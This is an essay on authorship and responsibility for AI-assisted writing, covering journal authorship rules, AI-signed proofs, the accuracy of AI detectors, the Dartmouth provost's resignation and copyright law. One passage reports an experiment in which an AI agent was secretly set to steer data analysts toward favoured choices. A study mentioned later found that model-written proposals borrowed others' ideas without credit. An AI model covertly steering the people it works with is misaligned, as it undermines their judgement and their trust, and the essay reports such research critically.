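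Ryan nevertheless wants scholars to use language models, and accepts that writing good prompts often takes real understanding of the literature. Ryan proposes a new kind of article, the "Research-Discovery Report". The scholar would be the author of a report on how she got the result, and would submit her prompts, the names of the models and an account of her method. Her name would then stand for work she had done. One weakness is that Ryan asks her to check the "easily checkable parts", such as the references. The argument is usually the hard part of a theoretical paper, and the ICMJE holds authors responsible for that too.

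*Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (Schuklenk, 2026) proposes separating responsibility from authorship altogether. Schuklenk has edited *Bioethics* for 25 years, and some people now send the journal two or three full-length manuscripts a week on a wide range of topics. He argues that editors cannot reliably find out who wrote a sentence and don't need to. In his view, a journal needs a guarantor, an identifiable person who vouches that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who accepts professional consequences if they are not. Universities and funders can investigate who deserves the credit.

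This would make an editor's job easier, but anyone can sign a statement accepting responsibility. A person who submits three papers a week on different subjects has probably not checked them well. Accountability requires both an obligation to answer for the work and the ability to do so, and she has only the obligation. Hiring committees would also struggle to find out who did the work, since they may see only a list of publications.

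Plenty of human authors can't answer for their papers either. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, points out that in large medical collaborations there is often nobody who understands every part of a study well enough to vouch for all of it. A data analyst may have little grasp of the hypothesis. Levy sees three possible responses:

- Journals could drop accountability as a condition, and might then have to accept AI systems as authors.
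- They could enforce it strictly, and take authorship away from a great many scientists.
- They could make each author accountable for her own contribution only, which would still exclude AI.

Helgesson and Bülow think ICMJE's condition already means the last of these, according to a summary of their reply to Levy on the Ethics Blog of Uppsala University's Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics. They add a duty to speak up about suspected problems in other people's parts of the study and to help get them investigated.

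Their reading works for a team of people. But when a researcher works only with a language model, no colleague can answer for the model's part. She has to answer for everything, perhaps including a statistical analysis that she doesn't understand.

A person can also be accountable for words they didn't contribute. Palfrey (2026) gives an example in *Academic Writing and AI*, as one of three cases he wrote down after a dispute over AI use led the provost of Dartmouth College to resign. Palfrey, a visiting professor of law, has a theory that people once believed knowledge came from God, later believed it came from clever humans, and that machines now increasingly produce it. He asks how he could properly turn this theory into a scholarly article.

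In his first case, he asks an AI system what it thinks of the theory. He considers this no worse than asking another law professor over lunch, though some disclosure might make sense. In the second, the system writes a whole law review article from his three notes, and he submits it verbatim without telling anyone. He calls this "a big problem". In the third, a research assistant or a journal editor uses AI to edit his article, and he never finds out. Palfrey thinks he would still be responsible, just as he would be if the assistant had pasted in plagiarised text, because the article carries his name and he should have supervised the assistant better. (This reasoning fits the assistant better than the journal editor, who doesn't work for him.)

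In the case of the secret edits, Palfrey must answer for sentences that he didn't write and doesn't know a machine wrote. He may have to correct and apologise for them, but that does not make him their writer. People hold him responsible because he put his name on the article, so his responsibility can't also have entitled him to put it there.

Hurshman and colleagues could reply that Jones has read what the model wrote, while Palfrey had no chance to assent to edits he didn't know about. They suggest that Jones gives the text her own intention by reviewing it and assenting to it as an expression of what she wants to say. But assent can't be enough by itself either, because a reader can agree with every sentence of someone else's paper without becoming its author. Jones has a better claim than that reader because the thesis was originally hers.

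*Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, describes a hypothetical researcher who works on a paper by email with a student who seems to be doing half the work. She then learns that the student was mostly feeding her emails to ChatGPT and sending back the answers. The post concludes that the student should come off the paper, though the researcher would feel strange signing it alone. Suppose the student then offered to check every line and take all the blame for mistakes. This might be useful, but it would not earn back the student's place under ICMJE's first condition. Accepting responsibility can complete a claim to authorship based on some contribution, but it can't replace that contribution.

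### How much credit people give an AI partner

COPE's position gives all the authorship to the humans. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) surveyed 155 IBM employees, who divided authorship differently. Each imagined writing an academic, professional or technical text at work with the help of a partner. The partner was an AI system for 77 of them and a human colleague for the other 78.

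Respondents decided how to share credit with a partner after nine types of contribution, ranging from spelling corrections to new ideas, and after five amounts of writing. The researchers also varied whether the partner acted on request or unasked, and whether it wrote the text or only made recommendations. They converted the answers to a scale from −3 to +3, where −3 means the respondent is the sole author, 0 means equal authorship, and +3 means the partner is the sole author. At −2 the partner gets only an acknowledgement, and at +2 the respondent does.

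These are some of the average scores:

| What the partner did | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Revised tone and style | −1.83 | −1.45 |
| Elaborated on the respondent's ideas | −1.17 | −0.69 |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Wrote about half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Turned the respondent's notes and ideas into cohesive writing | −0.04 | 0.17 |
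| Wrote the full text when asked | 2.05 | 2.70 |
| Wrote a complete text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 |

The AI got less credit than the colleague for nearly every contribution. The differences for new ideas, for developing notes and for writing a text without being asked could be due to chance, but the others in the table are statistically significant. For writing half the text, a colleague counted as an equal author and an AI system as a secondary one.

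Respondents gave people slightly more credit for requesting a full text from an AI than from a colleague. Their average answer for the AI was close to the point where the AI is the primary author and the person gets only an acknowledgement, while for a colleague it was closer to giving the person nothing. One respondent explained that the AI would not have written the article without a person driving the process. Others treated AI as a tool, or thought the person remained the primary author because human review was needed.

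Jones's case comes closest to the row about notes and ideas, where the average is almost exactly equal authorship. Scores for the AI partner in that row varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.54 on a seven-point scale, so some respondents would presumably have given Jones most of the credit and others rather little. COPE would accept only Jones as an author.

The survey is better evidence about contribution than about accountability, because the scenarios didn't specify whether the respondent had checked the text or agreed to answer for it. All the respondents worked for one company, and nearly a third of them developed, designed or studied generative AI as part of their jobs. He and colleagues also suspect that addressing respondents as "you" inclined them to favour themselves.

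Among people with an AI partner, 82% rated who started the work as important, compared with 62% of people with a human partner. One respondent would credit an AI as an author only if it contributed ideas or writing before any human did, which they believed was impossible.

### Who signs an AI's proof?

In May 2026 OpenAI released a paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about the answer. The paper lists a single author, "OpenAI".

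An earlier post on Computational Complexity named the researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result, and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the process. Those people had done some of what Jones did, but Bubeck did not think this set them apart from the colleagues who had built the model.

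A company can meet COPE's legal objections, since it can hold copyright and declare its interests. But a mathematician who doubts a step in the proof needs a person to ask. ICMJE allows a group to sign a paper under a collective name if the paper also identifies the members who can take credit and responsibility. The blog Computational Complexity makes a similar suggestion, and compares the OpenAI paper with the one that verified the Higgs boson. The "ATLAS Collaboration" signed that paper and listed nearly three thousand people at the end. A commenter there called the OpenAI paper's missing names deceptive marketing.

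The same post would take OpenAI off the byline of any proof that an outsider found with the model after its release. Even if she had typed only one prompt, the model would be a tool by then, and she would only have to disclose its role. This matches how we treat other software. But OpenAI's work on the model would have contributed just as much to the outsider's proof as to its own, so contribution can't explain the difference. A better explanation is that the outsider chose to pose the problem and can answer for the result. That view gives a lot of weight to responsibility and a single prompt, and Ryan would probably object.

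Anthropic soon announced a different disproof of the same conjecture, and a commenter on the blog said that "Claude", the company's AI model, was now an author. Another reader proposed crediting the person who gave the prompt, but then learned that AI had generated the prompt too. By November, Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* described it as settled practice that OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

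Listing Claude is more informative about where a proof came from than listing the company. Doing so conflicts with COPE's position, but that position is for journals, and a company that releases its own papers can ignore it. Segerdahl, who edits the Ethics Blog, would also object. He doubts that a chatbot can make a significant intellectual contribution, because it can't critically assess its own ideas. That doubt is hard to maintain about a model that has disproved a famous conjecture. The more serious problem is that a byline with only Claude on it names nobody who can answer for the paper.

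Taking responsibility may matter less in mathematics than in medicine. A doctor who reads about a drug trial can't inspect the patients, so she has to trust whoever ran it. A mathematician can check a proof by reading it, and software can check it if someone has written it in a formal language. However, the software can't check whether the paper properly credits earlier mathematicians.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, takes the opposite approach to Anthropic's. According to Quanta, the declaration reserves credit for humans. The Lorentz Center, which hosted the workshop where the declaration began, reports that the declaration also keeps mathematicians responsible for the correctness, originality and interpretation of their work. Originality may be the hardest of these to vouch for, because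 a mathematician can check each step of a model's proof and still not know whether the idea came from a paper she has never read.

Reserving credit for humans doesn't guarantee that they will get it. In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman points out that mathematicians usually cite only the results they rely on directly. As AI-generated proofs multiply, the human work will lie further back in the chain of results and go uncited. The declaration acknowledges that AI may obscure human labour, but profbachman finds nothing in its recommendations that would prevent this.

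Human authors sometimes credit AI with the main ideas in their work. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points of a network with the least total weight. The algorithm solved a problem that had been open for decades. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

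ICMJE's conditions don't bind computer scientists, but Khanna, Putterman and Song would easily meet three of them. They reviewed the work critically, approved it and can answer for it, probably better than many medical co-authors can answer for theirs. The condition about conception is harder to meet, because they credit the main ideas to their model, whereas Jones brought a thesis to hers. They would have to argue that setting the problem and making the solution understandable was a substantial contribution.

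That argument is stronger in mathematics than in most fields, because a proof that nobody understands is of limited use to other mathematicians. But it supports a claim to have explained the algorithm, not to have discovered it. Ryan's separate category of article would suit their paper well. Without such a category, readers can learn from the names who understands the result and stands behind it, but they need the statement about AI to learn where the ideas came from.

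## Do the user's intent and the origin of the words settle the matter?

Khanna, Putterman and Song told their readers that a model had supplied the main ideas of their algorithm. Many writers who use AI don't disclose it, so anyone who suspects them has to find out where the words came from and what the writer intended by keeping quiet. These two questions usually come up together. An accuser says that a machine wrote the text, and the writer answers that she used it only as an editor.

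### Deceit, carelessness and honest mistakes

Suppose Ana, Ben and Mei take a course that forbids students from having AI rewrite their essays. Each writes a draft, has a chatbot rewrite it from top to bottom and hands in the result. Ana knows the rule and hopes her teacher won't notice. Ben never read the rule. Mei read it but thinks the chatbot's changes count as editing, which she believes the rule allows.

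Ana is trying to deceive her teacher. Ben is careless, which institutions rarely accept as an excuse. Under Dartmouth College's *Guidelines on using Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for Coursework*, students who are unsure what a course allows must ask the instructor, and failing to ask does not justify a breach. Mei is harder to judge. The human proofreaders in Harwood's study disagreed widely about how much to change, so a student may reasonably not know where editing stops.

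Mei may also be wrong about how much of the thinking was hers. In *Feels like thinking*, Requarth (2026) doubts that writers can tell. He describes an Anthropic experiment in which trained data analysts worked with an AI agent that the researchers had secretly set to favour one option on each of four analytical choices. When each choice came up, the agent made the best case for its option, without hiding data or misreporting results. Requarth takes the study as a sign that people who sincerely call an idea their own may be mistaken. The study concerned statistics, not prose, but writing an essay also involves dozens of small choices with more than one defensible answer.

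The teacher can't tell from the essays how well Ana, Ben or Mei writes. Their intentions matter for what she does next. She might report Ana and let Mei write the essay again without a penalty, but she can't give Mei a mark for the prose just because Mei meant well.

Good intentions do not turn substitution into assistance. Suppose English is Mei's second language and she had a chatbot rewrite her essay to spare her teacher the mistakes. The essay still shows the chatbot's English. The same rewrite might count as assistance in a lab report for a chemistry course that didn't assess her prose, but that would be because of what the course assesses, since her motive would be the same. Telling the teacher what the chatbot did would keep him from assuming the English was hers, even if she told him only because she was afraid of getting caught.

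A bad intention does not necessarily make light help deceptive. If Ana runs a grammar check that the course permits, hoping her teacher will overrate her English, she wants to deceive the teacher but does not, because the teacher knows that students may use the software and can allow for it. Even light help is serious, however, when it does the task being tested. An applicant for a proofreading job who has AI correct the sample passage may change only a dozen characters, but the employer only wanted to see whether the applicant could make those corrections. It makes no difference to the employer whether the applicant was dishonest or misunderstood the instructions.

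Intent does matter when it leads to a further act. If a student asks a chatbot to add some spelling mistakes to an essay the chatbot wrote, the change is tiny, but its only use is to hide who wrote the essay. And if a student denies using a grammar check when her teacher asks, the lie is misconduct even though the check was permitted.

### What a detector can show

An AI detector can flag human writing (a false positive) or pass AI writing (a false negative). False positives are the greater worry when someone can lose a degree or a job over a flag.

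Early AI detectors produced many false positives. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for second-language speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they misclassified few essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors relied heavily on how predictable a text's words are, and people writing in a second language tend to choose common words. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the rate fell to about 12%, so a student who had written her own essay could reduce her risk of being flagged by using AI.

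Newer detectors are far more accurate. Pangram, the detector behind most of the recent exposures, is a neural network trained on human-written and AI-generated documents. In *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram*, Ruberry (2026) reports that people credit it with helping to sink a lucrative book deal and revealing AI use at the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. In a University of Chicago audit, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas compared Pangram with two other commercial detectors and an open-source one. Pangram's false positive and false negative rates were both close to zero, and it was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing much AI text.

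A false-positive rate of 0.5% can still matter when a university checks every essay. Suppose students hand in 20,000 essays and AI wrote one in ten. A detector that catches all of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others will lead to 2,000 correct accusations and 90 wrong ones, so about 4% of the accused students are innocent. If AI wrote only one essay in a hundred, there will be 200 correct accusations and 99 wrong ones, so about a third of the accused are innocent. The rate for a particular group can also be higher than the average. The 2023 study is too old to show how Pangram treats second-language writers, but it does show that a university should check how any detector treats them before relying on it. A committee at MIT (2026) advised against using detectors.

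A detector's result is hardest to use when the writer denies it. In November 2026 the *New York Times* published an essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert on cutting off relatives over politics. *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the detector Pangram rated the essay over 70% AI-generated and several other pieces Alpert published in 2026 over 90%. Alpert says that he used no AI for any of them and that the essay went through several rounds of revision with the newspaper's editors.

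The other pieces add less to the case against him than they seem to. If Pangram misclassifies his style as a chatbot's, it will probably do so with everything he writes. Work he published before ChatGPT existed would be a better test. If Pangram flagged that as AI-generated too, the detector would clearly be at fault.

### Drafts, keystrokes and chat logs

Records of the writing process can show things that the finished text cannot. Many word processors keep an edit history that shows a teacher whether an essay grew over several evenings or appeared all at once. Programs such as Grammarly Authorship record more, including which passages the writer typed, pasted in or generated with AI. Chat logs contain her requests to a model and its responses.

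The student with the essay about free buses used AI in several ways, and each would leave different traces:

| What she did | Detector | Edit history | Chat log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had her grammar corrected | probably human | her draft, with scattered small changes | her draft and the corrections |
| Had her draft paraphrased | probably AI | a pasted block | her draft and the new wording |
| Asked for an essay on the topic | probably AI | a pasted block | a one-line request and an essay |
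| Took her central idea from the assistant and wrote the essay herself | probably human | her own typing | the assistant's question about cost |

A detector can't reliably distinguish a paraphrase of her draft from an essay generated from a bare prompt, because the model chose the wording of both. An edit history can't either, unless she wrote the draft in the same file. So when a detector scores a text as 100% AI and its author says she wrote a full draft first, the score and her account may both be correct. The chat log would show whether she gave the model a draft, and it is the only record in the table with any trace of where her idea about cost came from.

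All these records have gaps. A student can read an essay off her phone and type it out, and the edit history will show only typing. It might also show that she never paused or revised, but software can imitate pauses and corrections. An honest student who drafts on paper and then types it up, or pastes her draft in from another program, has an edit history that looks like that of a student who cheated.

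Chat logs can mislead too. They show what the model offered, but not what the writer kept. A reader would have to compare Druckenmiller's log with his printed column, for example, to see how many of the chatbot's suggestions he rejected. A log may also cover only one of the writer's accounts, and the writer can delete it. Investigators need her cooperation to see her personal accounts, which may contain a good deal about her health, finances or other people. Asking for such a log from every student suspected only because of a detector's flag would be a heavy demand.

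### Where a model's ideas come from

A complete chat log can show that the user got an idea from the model, but not whether the model reproduced it from someone's paper.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, looked for such borrowing in research proposals and papers that language models had written. Earlier studies had asked experts how novel AI-generated ideas seemed. Gupta and Pruthi instead asked 13 experts to search for existing work that resembled 50 AI-generated documents. The experts judged that 12 of the documents (24%) either paraphrased an existing paper, with methods that matched step for step, or borrowed significantly from one. The original papers' authors confirmed these cases. The documents did not credit their sources.

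Ordinary plagiarism software mostly looks for shared wording, so it is poorly suited to finding this kind of copying. A paraphrase can keep very little of the original wording, as in the bus essay. Gupta and Pruthi tested automated checkers and found them inadequate for detecting plagiarised ideas.

One objection is that experts who are told to look for a source are likely to find one, since much human research also resembles earlier work. The confirmations help to answer this, though a researcher may be quick to recognise her own method in someone else's proposal. The instruction was also reasonable, because a reviewer who judges novelty from memory will miss any paper she hasn't read. A bigger reservation is that the models were those available by early 2025. A model that disproves a conjecture mathematicians believed has not found its answer in a published paper, so current systems can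 clearly do more than repackage, but they may still repackage when someone asks them for a proposal.

A researcher who submits one of those 12 documents may not intend to deceive anyone. She may disclose that a model wrote it and keep the log. The document still uses another scientist's idea without crediting him, and under COPE's position she is responsible for that. She can reduce the risk by searching the literature for the method instead of the phrasing, but that search requires expertise she may have hoped the model would supply.

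### The Dartmouth provost

The dispute at Dartmouth College that prompted Palfrey's three cases involved most of these difficulties. Santiago Schnell, a Venezuelan-born mathematical biologist, was the college's provost, its chief academic officer. In August 2026 he published a column in the *Washington Post* about cheating with AI. It called for degrees that show separately what graduates can do on their own and with AI's help.

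On 26 August the news site Semafor reported that Pangram had scored the column as 100% AI-written. Palmer (2026), in *Dartmouth Provost’s ‘AI Dependency’ Sparks Backlash*, describes it as one of ten guest essays from three national newspapers that Pangram scored at 80% or more. Schnell told Semafor that he had written the column from his own thinking, then used ChatGPT to "refine a few arguments", check the grammar and submit the piece.

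The student newspaper tested more of his work, and The Dartmouth's *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026) reported a median score of 96% for his articles and opinion pieces from that year. (About half the pieces scored at least 96%. Some later reports wrongly suggest that the figure is the share of his words that AI wrote.) The paper also ran a control that would help in Alpert's case, by testing Schnell's writing from before the release of ChatGPT. That writing came out as human, according to ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026), which makes it less likely that Pangram flagged the later work merely because of the style of a man who writes in five languages.

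Schnell told the newspaper by email that he used AI for copyediting, clarity, organisation and efficiency. A detector also flagged that email. He replied that he "developed the substance and wrote a draft" of the email before using an AI tool on the language. He said language models did not choose his research problems, design his projects or "substitute for my research, intellectual judgment or authorship". He also denied that the *Post* column was "100% AI-written". If he wrote the column the way he says he wrote the email, his denial and Pangram's score are compatible.

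### What the committee asked and found

On 25 September Dartmouth's president, Sian Leah Beilock, appointed a committee of five: two computer scientists, a linguist, the director of creative writing and a trustee who is a professor of medicine at Stanford. Dartmouth College's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) sets out the four questions she gave them:

- Did Schnell meet the publications' requirements on using and disclosing AI?
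- How did he use AI in his academic and published writing?
- Was he honest about it?
- Would his use of AI violate Dartmouth policy?

The committee needed to know what Schnell had asked AI to do and whether he had told his publishers, so it relied on his own messages and on logs from his Dartmouth account with Claude. It did not use Pangram or any other AI tool to decide how much AI he had used. Palmer (2026), in *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use*, notes that experts consider detectors potentially unreliable, and a percentage would not have helped the committee much anyway.

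The logs concerned *Reaction Acceleration*, a paper on chemical kinetics of which Schnell was the sole author. The journal *ChemSystemsChem* published it on 16 September. The committee concluded that he had used Claude to edit the manuscript substantially, troubleshoot code and generate figures after peer reviewers had asked for major revisions.

In the prompts the committee quotes, Schnell asked Claude to imagine it was an expert reviewer and write a report on the paper. He supplied the paper and code files, and told Claude to make "the corrections" and list its changes so that he could look at them. He asked Claude to remove a legend from one figure, where a label also overlapped a line. He asked whether the paper contained any scientific problem or contradiction that should stop him from submitting it. In the last prompt, he said that he had corrected the introduction himself and that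 ChatGPT had written "a version of the response". He asked Claude to check that version and say whether it would change anything in its own version.

Moving a label on a figure is very minor help. Looking for scientific contradictions is much more than copyediting, though a colleague might do it informally and be thanked in the acknowledgements. It is unclear from the prompts whether "the corrections" came from the human reviewers, Schnell or Claude. If Claude proposed them in its imaginary review, it supplied both the criticism and the remedy. The response is more troubling if, as seems likely, it was the reply to the peer reviewers, because reviewers read such a reply partly to see whether the author has understood their objections, and here two AI systems had each written one.

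However, the quoted prompts contain no request for Claude to supply a research question or a first draft. Schnell came with a paper and asked for a list of changes to inspect.

The journal required authors to disclose help of this kind when Schnell submitted the paper and when it accepted and published it. He disclosed nothing at submission or publication. The committee found a second breach in the *Post* column, where his failure to disclose his use of AI was in "clear violation" of the newspaper's stated policy. This finding didn't depend on any detector's score, since Schnell had already told Semafor that he used ChatGPT on the column.

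### Was he honest about it?

The committee found that Schnell "was not forthcoming about his AI use". It did not say he had planned to deceive anyone, and his explanations combine Ben's excuse with Mei's.

On 22 September he wrote to Beilock that he had relied on the journal's pre-2025 author instructions and had not checked the new ones, which was careless. He added that the new instructions required disclosure only if AI was used to develop a paper, edit it substantively or translate it, and that "This wasn't the case", which amounts to claiming that he used AI only for light editing. He conceded that disclosing his use of AI would have been the best approach.

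The committee found no support for his account of the rule. By its reading, the publisher had required disclosure since at least 2023, so the older instructions would not have excused him either. Carelessness could explain that mistake, because someone who doesn't check the rules can easily be wrong about their history.

His next explanation is harder to attribute to carelessness. On 6 October, after the committee had started work, he told the journal that he had used ChatGPT to refine the language, improve the exposition, review Python code and check the paper for consistency. He did not mention Claude, although the logs of his Dartmouth account showed that he had used it for the same paper. A correction that leaves out a system he used so much does little to show good faith, though he may have forgotten or thought that naming one chatbot was enough.

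The timing also counts against him a little. *ChemSystemsChem* published the paper three weeks after the Semafor story, when he had every reason to think about disclosure. He also wrote a column on separating students' own abilities from AI's, so he almost certainly knew that readers care about the difference.

The evidence had serious limits, most of which the committee acknowledged. Schnell had published at least 30 pieces since joining Dartmouth in July 2025, with seven more on the way, and the committee had less than a month before its first deadline. It examined only work of which he was sole or lead author, and concentrated on pieces where the publisher had a rule, records of AI use existed, and the disclosure was incomplete or missing. Breaches were most likely in those pieces, so two breaches are weak evidence about the rest of his work.

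Schnell handed over his college laptop, but not the logs of the personal AI accounts he used for his academic and public writing. He also did not meet the committee at the time it requested or suggest another. The missing logs might have revealed heavier use of AI, or they might have supported his account by showing long drafts of his own and many rejected suggestions. The committee accepted that information he had might have added to its findings.

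It reported on 27 October that he had fallen short of the standards in Dartmouth's code of ethical conduct, its academic honor principle and its medical school's professionalism policy. It was not following the procedures for complaints under those policies, and it recommended no discipline. Schnell resigned the next day, less than two weeks before faculty leaders were due to hold a no-confidence vote. Dartmouth College's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026), a message from Beilock, describes the resignation as his decision.

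### The complaint that he lost his job for editing

Hendershott (2026), in *Dartmouth Sacrifices Its Provost to the AI Panic*, calls Schnell a scapegoat. She compares his use of AI with the work of the copy editor on her latest book, who corrected grammar, dates and footnotes, pointed out unclear arguments and partly revised some sentences. Hendershott says she might have been treated similarly if AI had made the same changes. She sees a big difference between "outsourcing thought and refining expression", and argues that Schnell's critics ignored it because they cared only that he had used AI.

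Hendershott is right that many of Schnell's critics began with a detector's percentage, which doesn't distinguish the two. Warner (2026), in *AI for Me, but Not for Thee*, concluded in September that Schnell no longer appeared to write his own opinion pieces and academic articles. The logs don't support such a broad conclusion about the chemistry paper. Hendershott also says that nothing in the public record suggests that AI supplied his scientific expertise, findings or judgement. This is fair about the findings but less fair about judgement, because Schnell asked Claude whether the science contained a problem that should stop him from submitting the paper.

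Her comparison leaves out that he broke a disclosure rule. The journal allows scientists to use AI to refine their wording if they disclose it. Dartmouth's guidelines for students include a model acknowledgement, with the prompt and date, for an essay that Claude only *proofread*. If a first-year student should report that Claude found her typos, it isn't harsh to expect the provost to report that Claude edited his manuscript and made his figures.

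Other critics say the college had no clear rules of its own. In The College Fix's *Provost resigned after probe over AI use* (2026), one scholar likens AI in higher education to the "wild, wild west", where nobody can fairly be punished. The objection has some force against the finding on Dartmouth's policies, since general standards of ethics and professionalism are easy to reinterpret in hindsight. It is much weaker against the findings on the journal and the newspaper, which had AI rules that anyone submitting work could have read.

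Palmer cites a 2026 survey in which 65% of chief academic officers said they used AI to draft messages to faculty, staff or students, so Schnell's habits may have been fairly ordinary for a provost. But colleagues don't read a provost's administrative memos to judge the provost's academic ability.

### The four criteria applied

Schnell's contribution gives him a good claim to be the author of the chemistry paper. He brought a manuscript to Claude, and nothing in the quoted prompts suggests that the research question or the main result came from a model. If he also did the research, as he says, Claude's work was assistance, though of a kind the journal wanted to know about. His authorship of the column is less certain, because an opinion piece consists mostly of argument and wording, and by his own account ChatGPT refined some of the arguments. Without the log, no one else can tell whether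 ChatGPT tightened his reasoning or replaced it.

Accountability gives a different result. His was the only name on either piece, so he was clearly obliged to answer for both, and he asked Claude for a list of its changes, as a responsible author should. He may well be able to defend every equation, but being accountable also means explaining how the work came about when someone has a good reason to ask, and the committee did not get the logs or the meeting it wanted. Because this failure came after publication, it can't make Claude the author of anything.

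The evidence about his intent is mixed. He may have thought of AI as an editor, neglected the rules and then become defensive, or he may have preferred that readers not know. The committee could find that he was not forthcoming without deciding which was true. If it had needed to prove that he intended to deceive when he submitted the paper, the quoted prompts would not have been enough.

The origin of the words is clearest for the chemistry paper, where the logs record particular requests, even though the wording matters less there than in the column. It is least clear for the column, because Pangram's score can't show what was in Schnell's draft.

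The committee did not have to reconcile these results, because it was asking whether Schnell had followed the rules that applied to him. A short note about ChatGPT and Claude in *ChemSystemsChem* could have prevented the breach of the journal's rules. The paper's wording, the source of its ideas and Schnell's ability to defend them would have stayed the same.

Stanley Druckenmiller's column in the *Wall Street Journal* had the same Pangram score as Schnell's, and he also did not disclose in print that he had used AI. He told a reporter, "I write everything using AI now" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*). Requarth notes that both men offered essentially the same defence, that the ideas were theirs. But the *Journal* lets its opinion writers use AI without disclosing it (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted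 Writing*), and Druckenmiller's editor vouched for him. Even so, readers who assumed that he had chosen his own words were no better informed than Schnell's.

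## How much human work does copyright law require?

Santiago Schnell and Stanley Druckenmiller both defended their columns by saying that the ideas were their own. That defense wouldn't help either man in a copyright dispute, because copyright protects *expression*, the particular words, images or sounds that convey an idea, and not the idea itself. When an AI system has helped to make a work, the legal question is whether a human "has determined sufficient expressive elements", according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025). The editor's letter in *Scientific American* credited the AI system with the form and the editor with the soul. Because copyright depends on the form, the editor would lose much of any copyright claim if that description were taken literally.

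Copyright does not depend on whether someone cheated. A student who hands in a ghostwritten essay is cheating, but the essay still has full copyright, which normally belongs first to the ghostwriter. The student who got her central idea from a chatbot's question about cost and then wrote every sentence herself owns the copyright in her essay, even if her philosophy tutor disapproves.

Copyright also doesn't settle who deserves credit for a discovery. Khanna, Putterman and Song can own the wording of their paper, but copyright would not give them the algorithm even if they had thought of it unaided. Hard work doesn't earn a copyright either. In *Feist* (1991), the US Supreme Court rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory and required at least a little creativity instead.

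### What the Copyright Office protects

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) is the fullest official account of how these principles apply to AI. The Office registers copyrights. An author has copyright as soon as she writes something down, but she generally has to apply for registration before she can sue in a US court. The Office's view therefore matters a great deal in practice, although judges can disagree with it.

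A writer who uses AI to copy-edit her manuscript, brainstorm or suggest an outline keeps the copyright she would have had without it, as long as she doesn't paste the AI's brainstorming or outline into her work. The U.S. Copyright Office looks at how she uses the system, not what kind of system it is. She could use the same chatbot to copy-edit one chapter and write the next.

An author's own expression stays hers after it has gone through an AI system, if people can still perceive it in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with roses growing out of it and had an AI system turn the drawing into a realistic picture of a cyborg. The US Copyright Office registered what remained of the drawing, such as the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems, but not the realistic lips or the lighting. It refused to register a photograph that an AI system had repainted in the style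 of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, partly because the original photograph was no longer clearly visible.

By the same reasoning, the student owns the reordered version of her paragraph about free buses, because it keeps nearly all her words. She may own very little of the paraphrase, even though it makes the same points, because it keeps almost none of her phrasing. Her points are ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and a 60-word paragraph has little expression apart from its wording.

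People can also earn copyright by arranging or changing AI output in creative ways. Kashtanova wrote a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, and generated its pictures with Midjourney, an AI image generator. The copyright registration covers the text and the way Kashtanova selected and arranged the words and pictures, but not the pictures themselves. Arranging only two or three items is generally not enough.

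### Why prompts fall short

A prompt may itself be copyrightable if it is creative enough. But the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not make the user the author of the output, relying on older cases about people who commission work from others. In one, an organisation conceived a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed suggestions and directions. An appeals court held that this was not enough for joint authorship. In another, a man had a printer rescale and reprint a collection of maps. He was the author because he had specified the result in detail and the printer only had to follow his instructions. An author can leave the execution to someone else if that work amounts to "rote or mechanical transcription".

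AI systems do much more than transcribe. The U.S. Copyright Office asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. Gemini determined the cat's breed and pose, left out the highly detailed wood that the prompt specified, and gave the cat a human hand. According to the Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), if someone asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the system determines the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line.

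The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Copyright Office that detailed instructions should be enough if the output reflects the user's original conception. Another commenter compared a user who keeps revising prompts to a painter who keeps dabbing at the canvas until the picture looks right. The Office replied that submitting a revised prompt is more like rolling the dice again, and that choosing a result you like is not the same as making it. Another professor, Daniel Gervais, had told the Office that he would not become a painter by walking into a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset and finding one.

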